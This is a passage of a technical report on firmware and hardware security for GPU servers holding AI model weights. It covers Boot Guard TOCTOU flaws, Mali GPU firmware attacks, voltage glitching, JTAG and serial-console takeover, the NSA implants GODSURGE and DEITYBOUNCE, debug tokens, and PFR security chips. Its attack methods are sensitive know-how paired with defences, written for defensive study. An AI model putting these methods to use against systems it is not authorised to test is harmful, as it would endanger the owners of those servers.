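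Finally, the firmware marks the boot block's region of flash as "not present". If forgotten code still tries to read that region, the CPU raises an error instead of fetching whatever the flash chip supplies. This step is probably the most valuable because it doesn't depend on the engineers having found every pointer. The error also includes the address the code tried to read, which helps developers find the mistake.

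Manufacturers have to turn the fix on, because Intel left it off by default from the fourth version of the changes onward. In an update to Intel's guide for manufacturers, Jiang tells them to enable it on any machine where Boot Guard verifies or measures the firmware. If they use one of Intel's ready-made firmware packages, they also have to make sure it includes the changes. The guide also warns that the automatic conversion can miss pointers stored in unusual structures. So having firmware newer than the fix doesn't guarantee that a server is protected.

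Bosch and Hudson told Intel about the flaw in January 2019. Intel had patches by that May, but they did not reach the main version of the open-source code until the summer of 2020. Hudson attributes the delay to the difficulty of fixing the whole class of flaws. Firmware companies and computer manufacturers then had to adapt the fix to their own products, and owners had to install it. Computerworld notes that some manufacturers had taken months to distribute UEFI updates for the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, and many older models never received them.

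Hudson also found a variant that this fix did not stop, CVE-2020-8705. When a computer wakes from sleep, its main memory still holds data, but the CPU has to start again from flash. Most manufacturers had set Boot Guard to check the firmware only when the machine started from fully off, because they wanted it to wake quickly, partly to meet Microsoft's two-second limit. An attacker could therefore change the flash while the machine slept and take control when it woke, with its secrets still in memory.

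Intel closed Hudson's report in February 2020 because Boot Guard was "functioning as designed". He then told the computer manufacturers, and Intel reopened the case in April. The manufacturers couldn't change the setting on machines they had already sold because it was stored in one-time fuses. Intel released a firmware update that November. Hudson assumes it makes Boot Guard check the flash on every wake-up, whatever the fuses say. He points out that if software can override the fuses, an attacker who controls that software could also turn the check off. Intel's list of affected firmware includes its server versions, but GPU servers rarely sleep, so this variant is mainly a risk for laptops.

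| Attack | Does the 2019 fix stop it? |
|---|---|
| Supplying an altered boot block on a second read during a normal start | Yes, if the manufacturer turned the fix on |
| Supplying an altered boot block when the machine wakes from sleep | No, this needs the 2020 update |
| Altering settings stored in flash | No, Boot Guard does not check them |
| Altering firmware that runs after the boot block | Only if the boot block checks and runs a copy in memory |

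The last row depends on the manufacturer's own code. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a set of rules for firmware developers, requires them to check the later firmware in memory. It also requires Boot Guard to check the boot block on every path through start-up, including waking from sleep, updates and recovery. Following both rules closes the gaps in the second and fourth rows.

### Firmware loading on Arm's Mali GPUs

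An attacker can sometimes change firmware after a check without touching the flash chip. Some processors receive their firmware from the operating system, which loads it from disk into memory. If the operating system can still write to that memory after the check, malicious software can swap the firmware as Bosch and Hudson's device does.

Arm's Mali GPUs, used mainly in phones and other small devices, have a small controller that schedules work and allocates resources. The operating system's driver supplies the controller's firmware, and in *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that nothing verified it. They loaded altered firmware that could write to GPU memory that even the operating system was not supposed to access. The firmware waited until the GPU had decrypted a user's data, then read the data directly.

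Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, proposes a defence. He also recognises that a signature check alone would not be enough, because an attacker who controls the operating system could overwrite the firmware after the check. His design therefore gives the job to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU, which the operating system can't change. The monitor:

1. computes the firmware's hash and checks the manufacturer's signature on the hash and a short description of the firmware;
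2. rejects the firmware unless its version number is higher than that of the last accepted version;
3. copies the firmware into the GPU controller's memory and locks that memory against changes;
4. records the new version number and allows the GPU to start protected work.

The published procedure hashes the firmware in the first step and copies it in the third. If the operating system could change the original between these steps, the monitor would check one version and copy another, which is the flaw the design is meant to remove. Hasan describes the sequence as atomic, meaning nothing can interrupt it, but another CPU core could still write to the original during the sequence unless the monitor had first blocked access to it. Copying the firmware first and then checking the locked copy would be safer.

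Taken literally, the version rule would reject the current firmware the second time the device started, because the firmware's version number would then equal the recorded one. The rule would have to accept equal numbers to work.

Over 100 runs, Hasan measured an average of 1.34 milliseconds for the hash and signature check and 0.22 milliseconds for the lock, a total of 1.56 milliseconds. He compares this with a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds. He ran everything in software on Google Colab, a cloud service for running Python programs, and not on a Mali GPU. He also used an ordinary file in place of the protected version counter. The figures show that the cryptography takes little time on a cloud computer, but they give little information about how long a real device would take to copy and lock memory.

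The security results have the same limitation. The prototype rejected altered firmware in all 50 attempts and outdated firmware in all 50 attempts. Hasan reports that it also blocked changes after the check, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made, and the lock it relied on was simulated. He acknowledges that the design needs testing on hardware and that the version without a hardware lock can't fully prevent changes while the device is powering off and on. FAARM isn't designed to stop an attacker with physical access.

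Hasan writes that the gap also affects accelerators in the cloud, but neither study attacked one. Lu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's GPUs have a secure processor that verifies firmware and that AMD does not allow modified firmware on the corresponding controller. The missing check on Mali GPUs therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of the same flaw in data-centre GPUs. An attacker might still be able to change the firmware on a data-centre GPU after it is checked and before it is used. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is possible on NVIDIA's GPUs because, as Lu and colleagues also note, the company has released few details about these processors.

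### Making the processor skip the check

After checking a firmware signature, the processor jumps to error-reporting code if the signature is invalid and otherwise continues starting up. An attacker who makes the processor skip that jump can run unsigned firmware without forging a signature or changing any bytes after the check.

Chips work reliably only within certain limits of voltage, temperature, clock stability and electromagnetic interference. Briefly exceeding one of these limits can change a bit in memory, corrupt an instruction, or make the processor skip one. Voltage faults are the cheapest to produce. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can target a smaller part of the chip, but they require more sophisticated equipment.

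A fault doesn't have to work often, because the attacker can restart the machine and try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 460 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker has to repeat the fault every time the machine starts, since it leaves no permanent change in the chip, but an implant on the board could do that automatically.

In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) demonstrated voltage faults on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip that combines CPUs with a GPU and that Tesla and Mercedes have used in their cars. The chip contained a hidden bootloader for factory tests. Fuses disabled it before sale, but a voltage fault made the chip start it anyway. The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges and extract the chip's permanent boot code and keys for decrypting later firmware.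 On the earlier Tegra X1, which Nintendo used in the Switch, others had skipped the signature check itself.

NVIDIA repeated the X2 experiments and confirmed the result. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips have countermeasures, although a firmware update could not easily fix the vulnerable chips already sold. Bittner and colleagues did not test the newer chips or any data-centre GPU.

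The Xbox 360 is an older example of the same method. A very short reset signal did not fully reset its processor, and attackers sent one during start-up to get past the signature check on the second stage of the bootloader. The signature scheme was sound, but the console's designers had not expected anyone to interrupt the processor in that way.

Harrison and colleagues recommend that chip and firmware designers make these attacks much harder by having the device read important data and make important decisions several times, with a random delay between repetitions. Suppose again that a fault has a 1% chance of defeating one check. If the attacker has to defeat two checks independently, the chance falls to 0.01%, and the attacker needs about 46,000 attempts instead of 460 to have the same 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Without the random delay, an attacker who had learned the interval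 between the checks could aim at both.

Harrison and colleagues also advise designers to avoid output signals that reveal when the check is about to happen. Chip designers can add internal filters that smooth out sudden changes on the chip's power and reset lines. A filter that removes very short reset signals would address the weakness in the Xbox 360. Microsoft designed its next console, the Xbox One, to treat "every exposed pin" on the circuit board as a possible point of attack. The owner of a GPU server can't add a filter to a finished chip and has to rely on the manufacturer for all of these measures.

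If a fault only skips the signature check, measured boot still records the altered firmware, so the attacker would need a second fault to interfere with the measurement. This protection disappears if the fault gives the attacker control of the root of trust, as it did on the Tegra X2, because they could then record any measurement they liked.

Server designers also have to consider faults that software can cause. Bittner and colleagues note that the voltage regulators of complex chips usually accept commands, and that software can sometimes send those commands. If a server's BMC can reach the regulators, an intruder who controls the BMC might be able to attempt a voltage fault without opening the case.

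Software can also cause faults in a GPU's memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, to corrupt the tables that an NVIDIA GPU uses to keep track of its memory. This let them read and change anything in that memory. They then used flaws in the GPU's drivers to take over the host computer, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The attack does not affect the firmware's signature check, but an intruder who gets full control of the host this way can then try the software routes to the flash chip that earlier attackers used.

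Two other studies from 2026 tested possible defences, both in simulation. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) examined CHERI, a processor design in which each pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach. In the attacks the study demonstrated, a single precisely aimed fault defeated this protection, although attackers limited to software would find such precision much harder to achieve. CHERI therefore does not remove the need to repeat the check.

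*InjectV* (Lentini, Fardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that simulates faults on processors using RISC-V, an open instruction set that NVIDIA also uses for controllers inside its GPUs. A designer can use it to find the decisions that a fault would most easily defeat before the chip is made. The researchers tested it on small benchmark programs, including a PIN check with added protection against faults, but not on the boot code of a commercial chip. They report that it took 95.8% less time than traditional fault-injection methods. Neither study shows how well a current server CPU or data-centre GPU would withstand a physical fault during its signature check.

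## Debug ports as a way around the flash

Signature checks can keep altered firmware in a flash chip from running, but a debug port lets an attacker change what a processor does after it has started genuine firmware. JTAG, the most common debug port, began as a way to test solder joints. Engineers later used the same connection to control processors.

### How JTAG works

In the 1980s, manufacturers began mounting chips with their contacts underneath, where test probes couldn't reach them. The Joint Test Action Group formed in 1985 to find a way to test those contacts from inside the chips, and its method became an industry standard in 1990.

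A chip that supports JTAG has a small circuit called the test access port, with two to five pins of its own. The port connects to an instruction register and several data registers. An outside tool sends an instruction, which selects a data register, and then sends data through that register.

Each register is a row of one-bit cells, and each clock pulse moves every bit along by one cell. A new bit enters at one end while an old bit leaves at the other, so the tool reads the register's old contents as it writes the new ones.

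Board designers often link several chips in a chain, with the output of one port feeding the input of the next, so that a single connector reaches them all. To work on one chip, the tool puts the others into bypass, where each adds only one bit to the chain. When the tool reads the 32-bit identification number of one chip in a chain of three, the chain behaves like a single 34-bit register.

Attackers can use JTAG in two ways. The first is boundary scan, which JTAG was designed for. A cell sits between each of the chip's signal pins and the chip's internal logic. The cell can record the signal on the pin or replace it with one the JTAG tool chooses. A factory tests a solder joint by setting a pin on one chip and reading the connected pin on another. The tool controls the pins directly, whatever program the chip is running.

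In processor debug, the port connects to a circuit inside the processor that can halt it, run one instruction at a time, read and change its memory, and let it continue. On most systems this works from the first instruction after a reset. RET2 Systems (2023), a security company that worked on JTAG access to the original Xbox's CPU, lists this early access as an advantage for research, along with not having to modify the machine's software. Both would also be useful to an attacker.

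### Writing the flash or changing the memory

With boundary scan, an attacker can control the pins that connect a chip to its flash and use them to write new contents. This is slow because the tool has to shift data through the whole row of cells to change a single pin. If the row has 1,000 cells and each bit sent to the flash needs two pin changes, every bit takes 2,000 clock pulses. With processor debug, the attacker can load a small program into memory and run it on the processor, which writes the flash at normal speed. Both methods have the same result as reprogramming the flash chip by hand.

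The attacker can also leave the flash unchanged. They let the processor start its genuine firmware, halt the processor after the signature check, change some instructions in memory and resume it. For example, they could replace a password check with code that accepts any password.

| | Writing the flash through the port | Changing the memory through the port |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The stored firmware | The copy that is running |
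| What happens at a restart | The change remains | The change disappears |
| Hash of the flash | Differs from the reference measurement | Matches the reference measurement |
| Secure boot | Can reject the firmware at the next start | Has already accepted the genuine firmware |

A hash of the flash covers only the flash's contents, so it catches the altered firmware in the middle column and misses the altered memory in the last one. Measured boot normally misses the altered memory too, because the processor recorded the hash of the genuine firmware before the attacker changed the copy in memory. The result resembles the TOCTOU attack on Boot Guard, but Intel's fix, which makes the CPU run the copy in memory, would not help here because the debug port can change that copy.

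Hashing the memory again later is useful only if a separate chip does it, because an attacker who controls the processor can change the program that computes the hash.

An attacker who wants model weights may not need to change anything. They can use the processor's debug port to read memory as well as write it, and the CPU has to decrypt data before using it. Encrypting the memory chips therefore doesn't stop a debug tool from reading data through the CPU, unless the CPU blocks debug access to the protected data.

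### GODSURGE, a permanent tool on the port

A change in memory lasts only until the next restart, but an attacker can leave a small device attached to the port to repeat the change every time the server starts. The NSA apparently had such a device by 2008.

Evidence of attacks through debug ports comes from the ANT catalogue, a 49-page list of NSA surveillance tools that the German magazine Der Spiegel published in December 2013. The leaker has not been publicly identified and may not have been Edward Snowden. One entry, priced at $500, is GODSURGE, software for a hardware implant called FLUXBABBITT that the agency added to intercepted Dell PowerEdge servers. The implant connected to the JTAG port of the server's Intel Xeon CPUs, and GODSURGE used that connection to install further malware at start-up.

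Infosec Institute's *A Close Look at the NSA Monitor Catalog* identifies FLUXBABBITT's targets as the PowerEdge 1950 and 2950. How FLUXBABBITT worked internally remains unclear. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2014), an Indian research institute, noted that nobody had exposed the technology behind it.

The NSA also had a tool that altered the flash on the same two models. *DEITYBOUNCE* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the agency's catalogue entry for this tool, which rewrote the server's BIOS so that the tool's code ran periodically while the operating system loaded. It supported four PowerEdge models and six specific BIOS versions. The agency could install it remotely or during an interception, and according to the catalogue, a non-technical operator could do so with a USB stick.

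Comparing the flash chip's contents with Dell's original would have revealed DEITYBOUNCE but probably not GODSURGE, since GODSURGE's code entered through the CPU. To find GODSURGE, the owner would have had to open the case and recognise the implant. DEITYBOUNCE was clearly easier to install, so the agency could choose between easier installation and a lower risk of detection.

It is debatable how far to trust all this. LevelBlue, a security company, pointed out in an undated post that nobody had yet come forward with one of these implants from a real system. Dell denied working with any government, and Infosec Institute found no sign in the catalogue that manufacturers had helped with the tools or even known about them.

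The method works. After the leak, hardware hackers started the NSA Playset, a project to build open-source copies of the catalogue's tools. Harrison and colleagues describe how the hackers used the same JTAG implant to change file permissions and bypass the login password in Linux, and to manipulate an industrial controller's outputs. The hackers blamed "design flaws" that "12-year olds" could exploit.

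### The Xbox 360's open GPU port

An open debug port on one chip can also help an attacker take over another. On the Xbox 360, attackers used the GPU's port in an attack on the CPU's software.

Harrison and colleagues trace the attack to a flaw in one version of the console's hypervisor, the software that checks and isolates everything else. Attackers first exploited it by making the video game King Kong load a malicious saved-game file, but they found it tedious to start the game every time they wanted to run their own programs.

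The hardware version removed that step by combining two weaknesses. The console did not check the firmware of its system management controller, a small separate processor, so attackers could alter that firmware in the flash. Microsoft had also left JTAG active on the GPU. These weaknesses let attackers load the King Kong code after the kernel had started, so checking the kernel's signature at start-up could not prevent the attack.

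A GPU server also has a management controller, GPUs with debug ports and a CPU whose memory the attacker wants to reach. The same attack might not work there, because GPU servers use different chips with newer protections. But locking the CPU's debug port isn't enough if another chip with an open port can write to the CPU's memory.

Gamers came to call any modified console a "JTAG", although the port only delivered a software exploit. After Microsoft fixed the hypervisor flaw, the modification stopped working on updated consoles. Attackers then found a way to restore the old version.

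The console stored the lowest version it would accept and protected this value with a keyed hash. It checked a submitted hash byte by byte and stopped at the first wrong byte, so a slightly longer wait meant that one more byte was right. Attackers could therefore find each byte separately, which took at most 256 × *n* guesses for a hash of *n* bytes instead of 256ⁿ. With 16 bytes, that is 4,096 guesses instead of about 3 × 10³⁸. The procedure took less than a day. A fix for a flaw that attackers can exploit through a debug port therefore also requires a reliable anti-rollback check, so that they can't reinstall the vulnerable version.

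### Serial consoles without a password

Many boards have another connection for engineers, the serial console, which carries text to and from the operating system. It can't halt the processor or change its memory directly, but an attacker can still use it to control the operating system if it accepts an administrator's commands without a password.

Harrison and colleagues explain how an attached device could take over a BMC through a console like the one Hudson found. The device waits for the BMC to boot and prompt the user to activate the console, then sends a single keystroke and receives full administrator rights. It can then change passwords and settings as an administrator would. The security researcher Monta Elkins demonstrated a similar attack on a commercial router, using a small microcontroller to reset a password and change the firewall settings to let an attacker in from the network.

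Checking the BMC's code finds nothing wrong, because the attack changes only passwords and settings, which the manufacturer's signature doesn't cover.

Manufacturers leave out the password because they assume that anyone who can reach the console is allowed to be there. That assumption is reasonable for a server in a locked room with trusted staff, but not for one that has spent a week in somebody else's warehouse. Requiring a password, or disabling the console in finished servers, would stop the attack at almost no cost.

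### When the BMC can debug the CPU

A JTAG attack normally requires someone to open the case. But companies that run thousands of servers don't want to send an engineer to every machine that crashes, so some server designs build the debug tool into the board.

ASSET InterTech's *Microsoft Project Olympus Schematics and Embedded JTAG Run-Control* describes an Intel Xeon server whose full schematics Microsoft published. The schematics include the hardware needed for "at-scale debug", in which a controller on the server's board halts and restarts the CPU through JTAG.

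The BMC is the obvious controller for this job because it keeps running when the CPU has stopped. Conventionally, debugging software on an engineer's computer sends requests over the network to a program on the BMC, and the BMC carries them out through its JTAG connection to the processor.

An intruder who has taken over the BMC could also use that connection, so the attack would require only a login to the BMC instead of a technician with the case open. The intruder could read the host's memory or alter its running software without writing to any flash chip. Restarting the server would remove the change, but the BMC could make it again.

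The BMC can send signals to the CPU's debug port, but a CPU with debug locked will not halt or expose its memory in response. The machines most at risk are therefore those whose operators unlocked the CPU to investigate a fault and forgot to lock it again. On some chips, boundary scan may remain available even when processor debug is locked, which could still let an intruder control the pins.

A server designer can reduce the risk by adding a switch that disconnects the BMC from the port, as long as the BMC's software can't operate the switch. There appears to be no published case of an intruder attacking a GPU server through its BMC's JTAG connection.

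The Register's *Intel's management engine* (2017) reports that Intel's chipsets since the Skylake generation have offered JTAG through USB, where engineers previously needed special equipment. Researchers at Positive Technologies used this route to get full debug access to the Management Engine, a separate processor in the chipset that can control the computer. A technician with physical access to a machine with this weakness might need only a USB port to do the same.

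### Closing the port

The simplest defence is to disable the port before the server leaves the factory. According to Harrison and colleagues, most microprocessors can disable JTAG permanently, either with a fuse or with configuration bits in write-protected flash. They recommend that manufacturers always do this in shipped products.

Chip designers often record a chip's lifecycle state in a group of fuses. A new chip starts in a test state with all its debug functions open, then moves to a development state and finally to a production state with those functions closed. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so the chip cannot return to an earlier state.

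A forgotten factory mode can defeat firmware encryption and integrity checks. One of the Xbox 360's disc drives had both protections, but anybody who got the drive into its manufacturing mode could reprogram it. This weakness was not visible in the drive's normal operation. The hidden factory bootloader in NVIDIA's Tegra X2 caused a similar problem, although an attacker had to induce a voltage fault to start it.

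The lock also has to withstand faults, because the chip must read its fuses or configuration bits at every start and a fault can corrupt the result. Harrison and colleagues mention a microcontroller whose debug port reopened after a voltage fault. As a partial remedy, they describe firmware that checks soon after start-up that the protection is still in place and reads no secrets before that check.

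Designers can also store an important decision in several bits instead of one. According to *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), the first updatable boot stage of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, represents true as the hexadecimal number 739 and false as 1d4. These numbers differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit produces a value that is neither true nor false. The same encoding would suit a debug lock if the chip treated every unexpected value as locked.

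Permanently closing the debug port may leave the manufacturer unable to find out why an expensive GPU board failed at a customer's site. Manufacturers therefore often want a way to reopen debug access on one device without opening it on all the others.

### Debug tokens for one device

A debug token is a signed permission that does this. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The device sends the manufacturer its serial number and a nonce.
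2. The manufacturer decides whether to allow debugging and, if so, signs a token that contains both values.
3. The device checks the signature and compares the values with its own.
4. If everything matches, the device opens the debug functions that the token permits.

NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* shows that the eRoTs in the company's GB200 switch trays support debug tokens. Each eRoT can report 64 numbered measurements, two of which concern tokens. Measurement 50, the "debug token configuration", is 36 bytes long and contains an 8-byte serial number, a 16-byte nonce and the 4-byte version number of the eRoT's firmware. The other 8 bytes describe the format or are not yet used.

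NVIDIA doesn't explain there how it issues tokens, but one would expect a token to include these values. The serial number would stop someone from using a token on a different eRoT. The nonce would stop them from reusing an old token on the same eRoT, as long as the eRoT has since chosen a new nonce. A 16-byte nonce has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so waiting for one to repeat is impractical. The version number would stop a token issued for one firmware version from working on another.

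A token system moves the risk to the manufacturer. Anyone who steals the signing key, or persuades an employee to sign a request, can unlock a device's debug port without attacking its hardware. For a company worried that a state will try to steal its model weights, the manufacturer's procedure for approving requests matters as much as the cryptography.

The code that checks tokens can also contain mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search the code of three open-source root-of-trust projects, whose maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. The researchers also studied 34 known bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. Fifteen of these involved missing permission checks, weak authentication, faulty signature checks or TOCTOU flaws.

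Mistakes like these could let a false token through. Attackers could not necessarily have exploited every bug, because the study also counted missing precautions that matter only against someone with an additional ability, such as physical access. A mistake in the permanent boot code is still serious, because the manufacturer can't correct it in chips it has already made.

### Withholding secrets from the person debugging

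A chip can limit what debug access exposes by removing its secrets before the port opens. This also protects the secrets from someone who misuses a valid token.

MacDonald and colleagues describe how Caliptra combines a secret unique to each chip with measurements of the firmware to produce the keys that sign its attestation reports. Firmware with a different measurement gets different keys. If the chip blocks access to the secret when debug opens, the person debugging can run any code they like but can't produce the genuine signing key. Caliptra applies this principle by clearing its stored keys in hardware when someone unlocks debug.

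The chip must erase its keys before it opens the debug port. If it opened the port first, an attacker could halt the chip before the erasure and copy the keys. The chip also needs a full reset after debugging, before it loads its secrets again. Without that reset, an attacker could leave altered code in memory, close the port and wait for the chip to reload its secrets.

Erasing a chip's own keys doesn't protect other data on the server. If someone opens the debug port on a CPU that is already processing model weights, they can read the weights unless the CPU also clears its memory. If the port is open before the weights arrive, erasing the keys helps only if the owner requires a valid attestation report before sending the weights, because a server that can't sign a report can still process them.

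### Recording that someone opened debug

The last defence is a record of debug token installations that a verifier can check later. In NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, this record is measurement 51, which is five bytes long. One byte shows whether a debug token has ever been installed and whether one is installed now, and the other four count the installations.

| History of the eRoT | Was a token installed? | Is one installed now? | Number of installs |
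|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has installed a token | No | No | 0 |
| Someone installed a token and it is still there | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Someone installed a token and later removed it | Yes | No | 1 |
| Someone installed and removed three tokens | Yes | No | 3 |

The count reveals repeated use. If an operator knows of one legitimate repair and the count later rises from 1 to 2, somebody has installed another token. An attacker can't realistically overflow the count back to zero, because that would take 2³² installations, or about 136 years at one per second.

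NVIDIA publishes a reference for measurement 51 but not for measurement 50, which contains a serial number and nonce specific to one device. It tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference. The reference for measurement 51 presumably describes an eRoT that has never had a token. If so, a verifier that requires an exact match will also reject a device after a legitimate repair, even if the repairer removed the token. The operator then has to replace the part or make an exception for it. If the exception covers only the exact count after the repair, the verifier would still detect the next installation.

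Verifiers shouldn't assume the debug record is always number 51. NVIDIA gives this list for trays with eRoT firmware version 01.04.0009.0000 or later, and warns that the numbers can change with later updates. The published references for each release show which measurement to compare.

The record covers only tokens, which several of the attacks above don't use. If a factory left the JTAG port open on another chip, an attacker can connect to it without changing the count. Debugging an unlocked CPU through the BMC doesn't change the count either, nor does using a device that types commands into a serial console. A fault that reopens a closed port also wouldn't count as an installation. After any of these attacks, measurement 51 could still be zero on a server the attacker controls.

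The count also does not show what somebody did with a token. One installation could mean that an engineer read an error log or that an attacker copied everything the port could reach. Each report describes only the moment when the eRoT signed it, so if somebody installed a token an hour later, the operator would learn of it only from the next report.

The record is also only as trustworthy as the eRoT that keeps it. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the count is stored in one-time fuses or in memory that the eRoT can rewrite. If the memory is rewritable, an attacker with enough control of the eRoT might be able to reset the count. If the eRoT's signing key were available during debugging, an attacker could sign a false count without resetting the stored one, and the verifier couldn't tell it from a true count.

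## Security chips that control access to the flash

More importantly, the eRoT that keeps the debug record also controls access to the flash of the component it protects. Board designers place this kind of security chip between a processor and its flash. NCC Group's *LeaPFRogging PFR Implementations* (2023) explains that the chip is a microcontroller or an FPGA that handles every read and write on the SPI connection. An intruder on the BMC can still try to write to the CPU's flash, as NVIDIA's testers did, but the write has to get past a chip that the BMC doesn't control.

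### One power-on, step by step

Suppose a security chip protects a server's BMC. A typical start goes like this:

1. The security chip starts from its own permanent boot code. It holds the BMC in reset, a state in which the BMC's processor runs nothing.
2. It reads the BMC's firmware from the flash, computes the hash and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. It checks that the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn the signing key and that the firmware isn't too old.
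4. If the firmware passes, the security chip releases the BMC from reset, and the BMC reads its firmware through the security chip. If the firmware fails, the security chip tries a second copy.
5. While the server runs, the security chip compares each write with a list of regions that may change. It lets the BMC save its settings but blocks changes to the code, except during a signed update.

Without the filter on writes, an intruder could alter the flash while the server was running. The signature check would detect the change at the next start, but by then the intruder might have damaged both copies of the firmware, leaving the server unable to start.

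The filter has to leave the settings writable, so a filter that protects only the code would still let an attacker change a setting such as Secure Boot, as NVIDIA's testers did.

An imitation flash chip can also get past the security chip with a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attack. The security chip reads the flash to check it, and the BMC then reads it again to run it, so the imitation can return valid firmware for the first read and malicious firmware for the second. If the security chip has enough memory to hold the firmware, it can prevent this by giving the BMC the copy it checked. Otherwise, the BMC needs to do its own check of the firmware it loads.

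### Protection, detection and recovery

In May 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the final version of SP 800-193, its guidelines for protecting the firmware of every device in a computer, including GPUs and management controllers. Manufacturers call their products for this PFR, short for "platform firmware resiliency", after the document's title.

The public draft, by Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, sets out three duties.

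| Duty | What the device has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Accept only authentic updates and block other ways of changing the firmware | The security chip blocks a write from an intruder on the BMC |
| Detection | Notice when firmware or important settings have changed | The security chip finds a wrong hash after someone has reprogrammed the flash by hand |
| Recovery | Restore the firmware and settings to a good state | The security chip starts the processor from a second copy and repairs the first |

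Some devices are too simple to do this themselves. The draft allows another device to do it for them, as long as that device meets the guidelines and the two communicate over a secure channel.

A manufacturer can follow the guidelines without performing all three duties. According to AMI, which sells a PFR product, a "Protected" platform may be unable to restore its firmware fully, while a "Resilient" one meets every guideline. Both labels cover only critical devices, which are those the computer needs to start and operate. A buyer therefore needs to know which label a server qualifies for and which of its devices count as critical.

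The rules for settings are weaker than those for code. A device has to check that a new setting is well formed and that an administrator approved it, but it doesn't have to authenticate stored settings before using them. An intruder with a stolen administrator password could probably pass both checks.

The draft also lets devices accept firmware through a "secure local update", in which someone approves the change by physically touching the machine. This can restore a server whose normal update no longer works, but Regenscheid warns that it may also expose the device to a dishonest administrator or anyone else with physical access. Leaving this option out would be safer on a server that handles valuable model weights.

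If the backup has the flaw that the attacker exploited, restoring it lets the attacker in again. Recovery also destroys evidence by overwriting the altered firmware, so Regenscheid recommends keeping a copy or a record of that firmware where practical.

A server can perform these duties without a separate security chip. *Signed Recovery*, part of a guide to UEFI firmware, lists Intel's equivalents. Signed updates and BIOS Guard provide protection, Boot Guard provides detection, and the UEFI firmware provides recovery. But the recovery code is in the same flash as the firmware it repairs, so an attacker who replaces the flash chip also removes the recovery code. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, many customers add a separate security chip because checks built into the processor protect too little.

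### Two slots for each firmware image

NVIDIA's eRoTs in the GB200 switch trays manage two copies of each component's firmware and two of their own, with each copy in a separate slot. According to NVIDIA, an update overwrites the slot that isn't in use, and the component then starts from that slot. If that succeeds, a background process copies the new firmware to the other slot, which may take a few minutes.

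The old release remains as a fallback in case the new one fails, until the copy finishes. After that, both slots hold the same release, so the eRoT can recover from damage to one slot, but a flaw in the release affects both.

The two slots are on separate flash chips, so if an attacker swaps one, the eRoT can use the other and the attack may achieve nothing. Swapping both would leave the component without valid firmware, so it wouldn't start. This would stop the server from working but wouldn't let the attacker control it.

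### An old image with a valid signature

A signature check alone can't stop an attacker from installing an old release with a known flaw. To prevent this, NVIDIA's eRoTs also use a security version number in each firmware image and a set of one-time fuses.

Suppose release A of a BMC's firmware has security version 3 and a flaw that lets anyone log in without a password. The manufacturer fixes the flaw in release B and gives it security version 4. Once the server has installed B, the security chip blows a fuse that raises the lowest acceptable version to 4. An attacker then writes release A directly to the flash. Its signature is still valid, but the security chip rejects the image because its security version is below 4.

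The minimum firmware version must be stored where an attacker can't change it. If it were in the flash chip, the attacker could restore the old minimum along with the old firmware, much as attackers did on the Xbox 360.

The chip also has to raise the minimum at the right time. If it blew the fuse before the background copy finished, the second slot would still contain release A, which the chip would now reject, so the server would have no usable backup for a few minutes. If it never blew the fuse, release A would still start. Regenscheid's draft requires update mechanisms to be able to prevent unauthorised rollback, so an owner can't assume that a particular server has already raised its minimum.

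Owners sometimes have a good reason to go back to an older release, such as when an update breaks something. After the fuse blows, they can go back only to releases that meet the new minimum security version. Manufacturers can leave them more choice by raising the security version only for security fixes.

Anti-rollback doesn't help if someone steals the manufacturer's private key, because the thief can sign new firmware with any version number. The manufacturer then has to revoke the key so that devices stop accepting it. NVIDIA's eRoTs have separate fuses for this. The table shows what a security chip would do with five images if the minimum version is 4 and the manufacturer has revoked key 1 but still uses key 2.

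| Image in the flash | Signing key | Security version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current release | Key 2 | 4 | Starts |
| Current release with one instruction changed | Signature doesn't match | 4 | Rejected |
| Old release | Key 2 | 3 | Rejected as too old |
| Attacker's image, signed with stolen key 1 | Key 1 | 9 | Rejected because of the revoked key |
| Attacker's image, signed with stolen key 2 | Key 2 | 9 | Starts until the manufacturer revokes key 2 |

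Both slots must contain firmware signed with the new key before the old key is revoked, or the server will reject its own firmware. The device must also already have the new key or a secure way to receive it. Regenscheid notes that an updatable key store makes it possible to recover from a stolen key, but may also be easier to tamper with.

Revocation would also have solved a problem that remained after Supermicro's last patches, because it would have made the old, vulnerable images invalid.

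### How Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start

A Hopper GPU and an external security chip on its board both check the GPU's first piece of updatable firmware. The clearest description is in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A forum reply is weaker evidence than a specification, but the Linux kernel's developer documentation confirms most of the description of what happens inside the GPU.

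Together, the two sources give this order:

1. The external chip, if the board has one, starts first. It authenticates the firmware for the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU, and loads it.
2. The FSP's boot ROM, permanent code inside the GPU, authenticates the same firmware again.
3. The GPU's driver on the host waits for the FSP to finish starting. It then sends the FSP the address of the next piece of firmware, called the FMC, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
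4. The FSP verifies the FMC and starts it.
5. The FMC verifies and loads the firmware for the GSP, the processor that manages the rest of the GPU.

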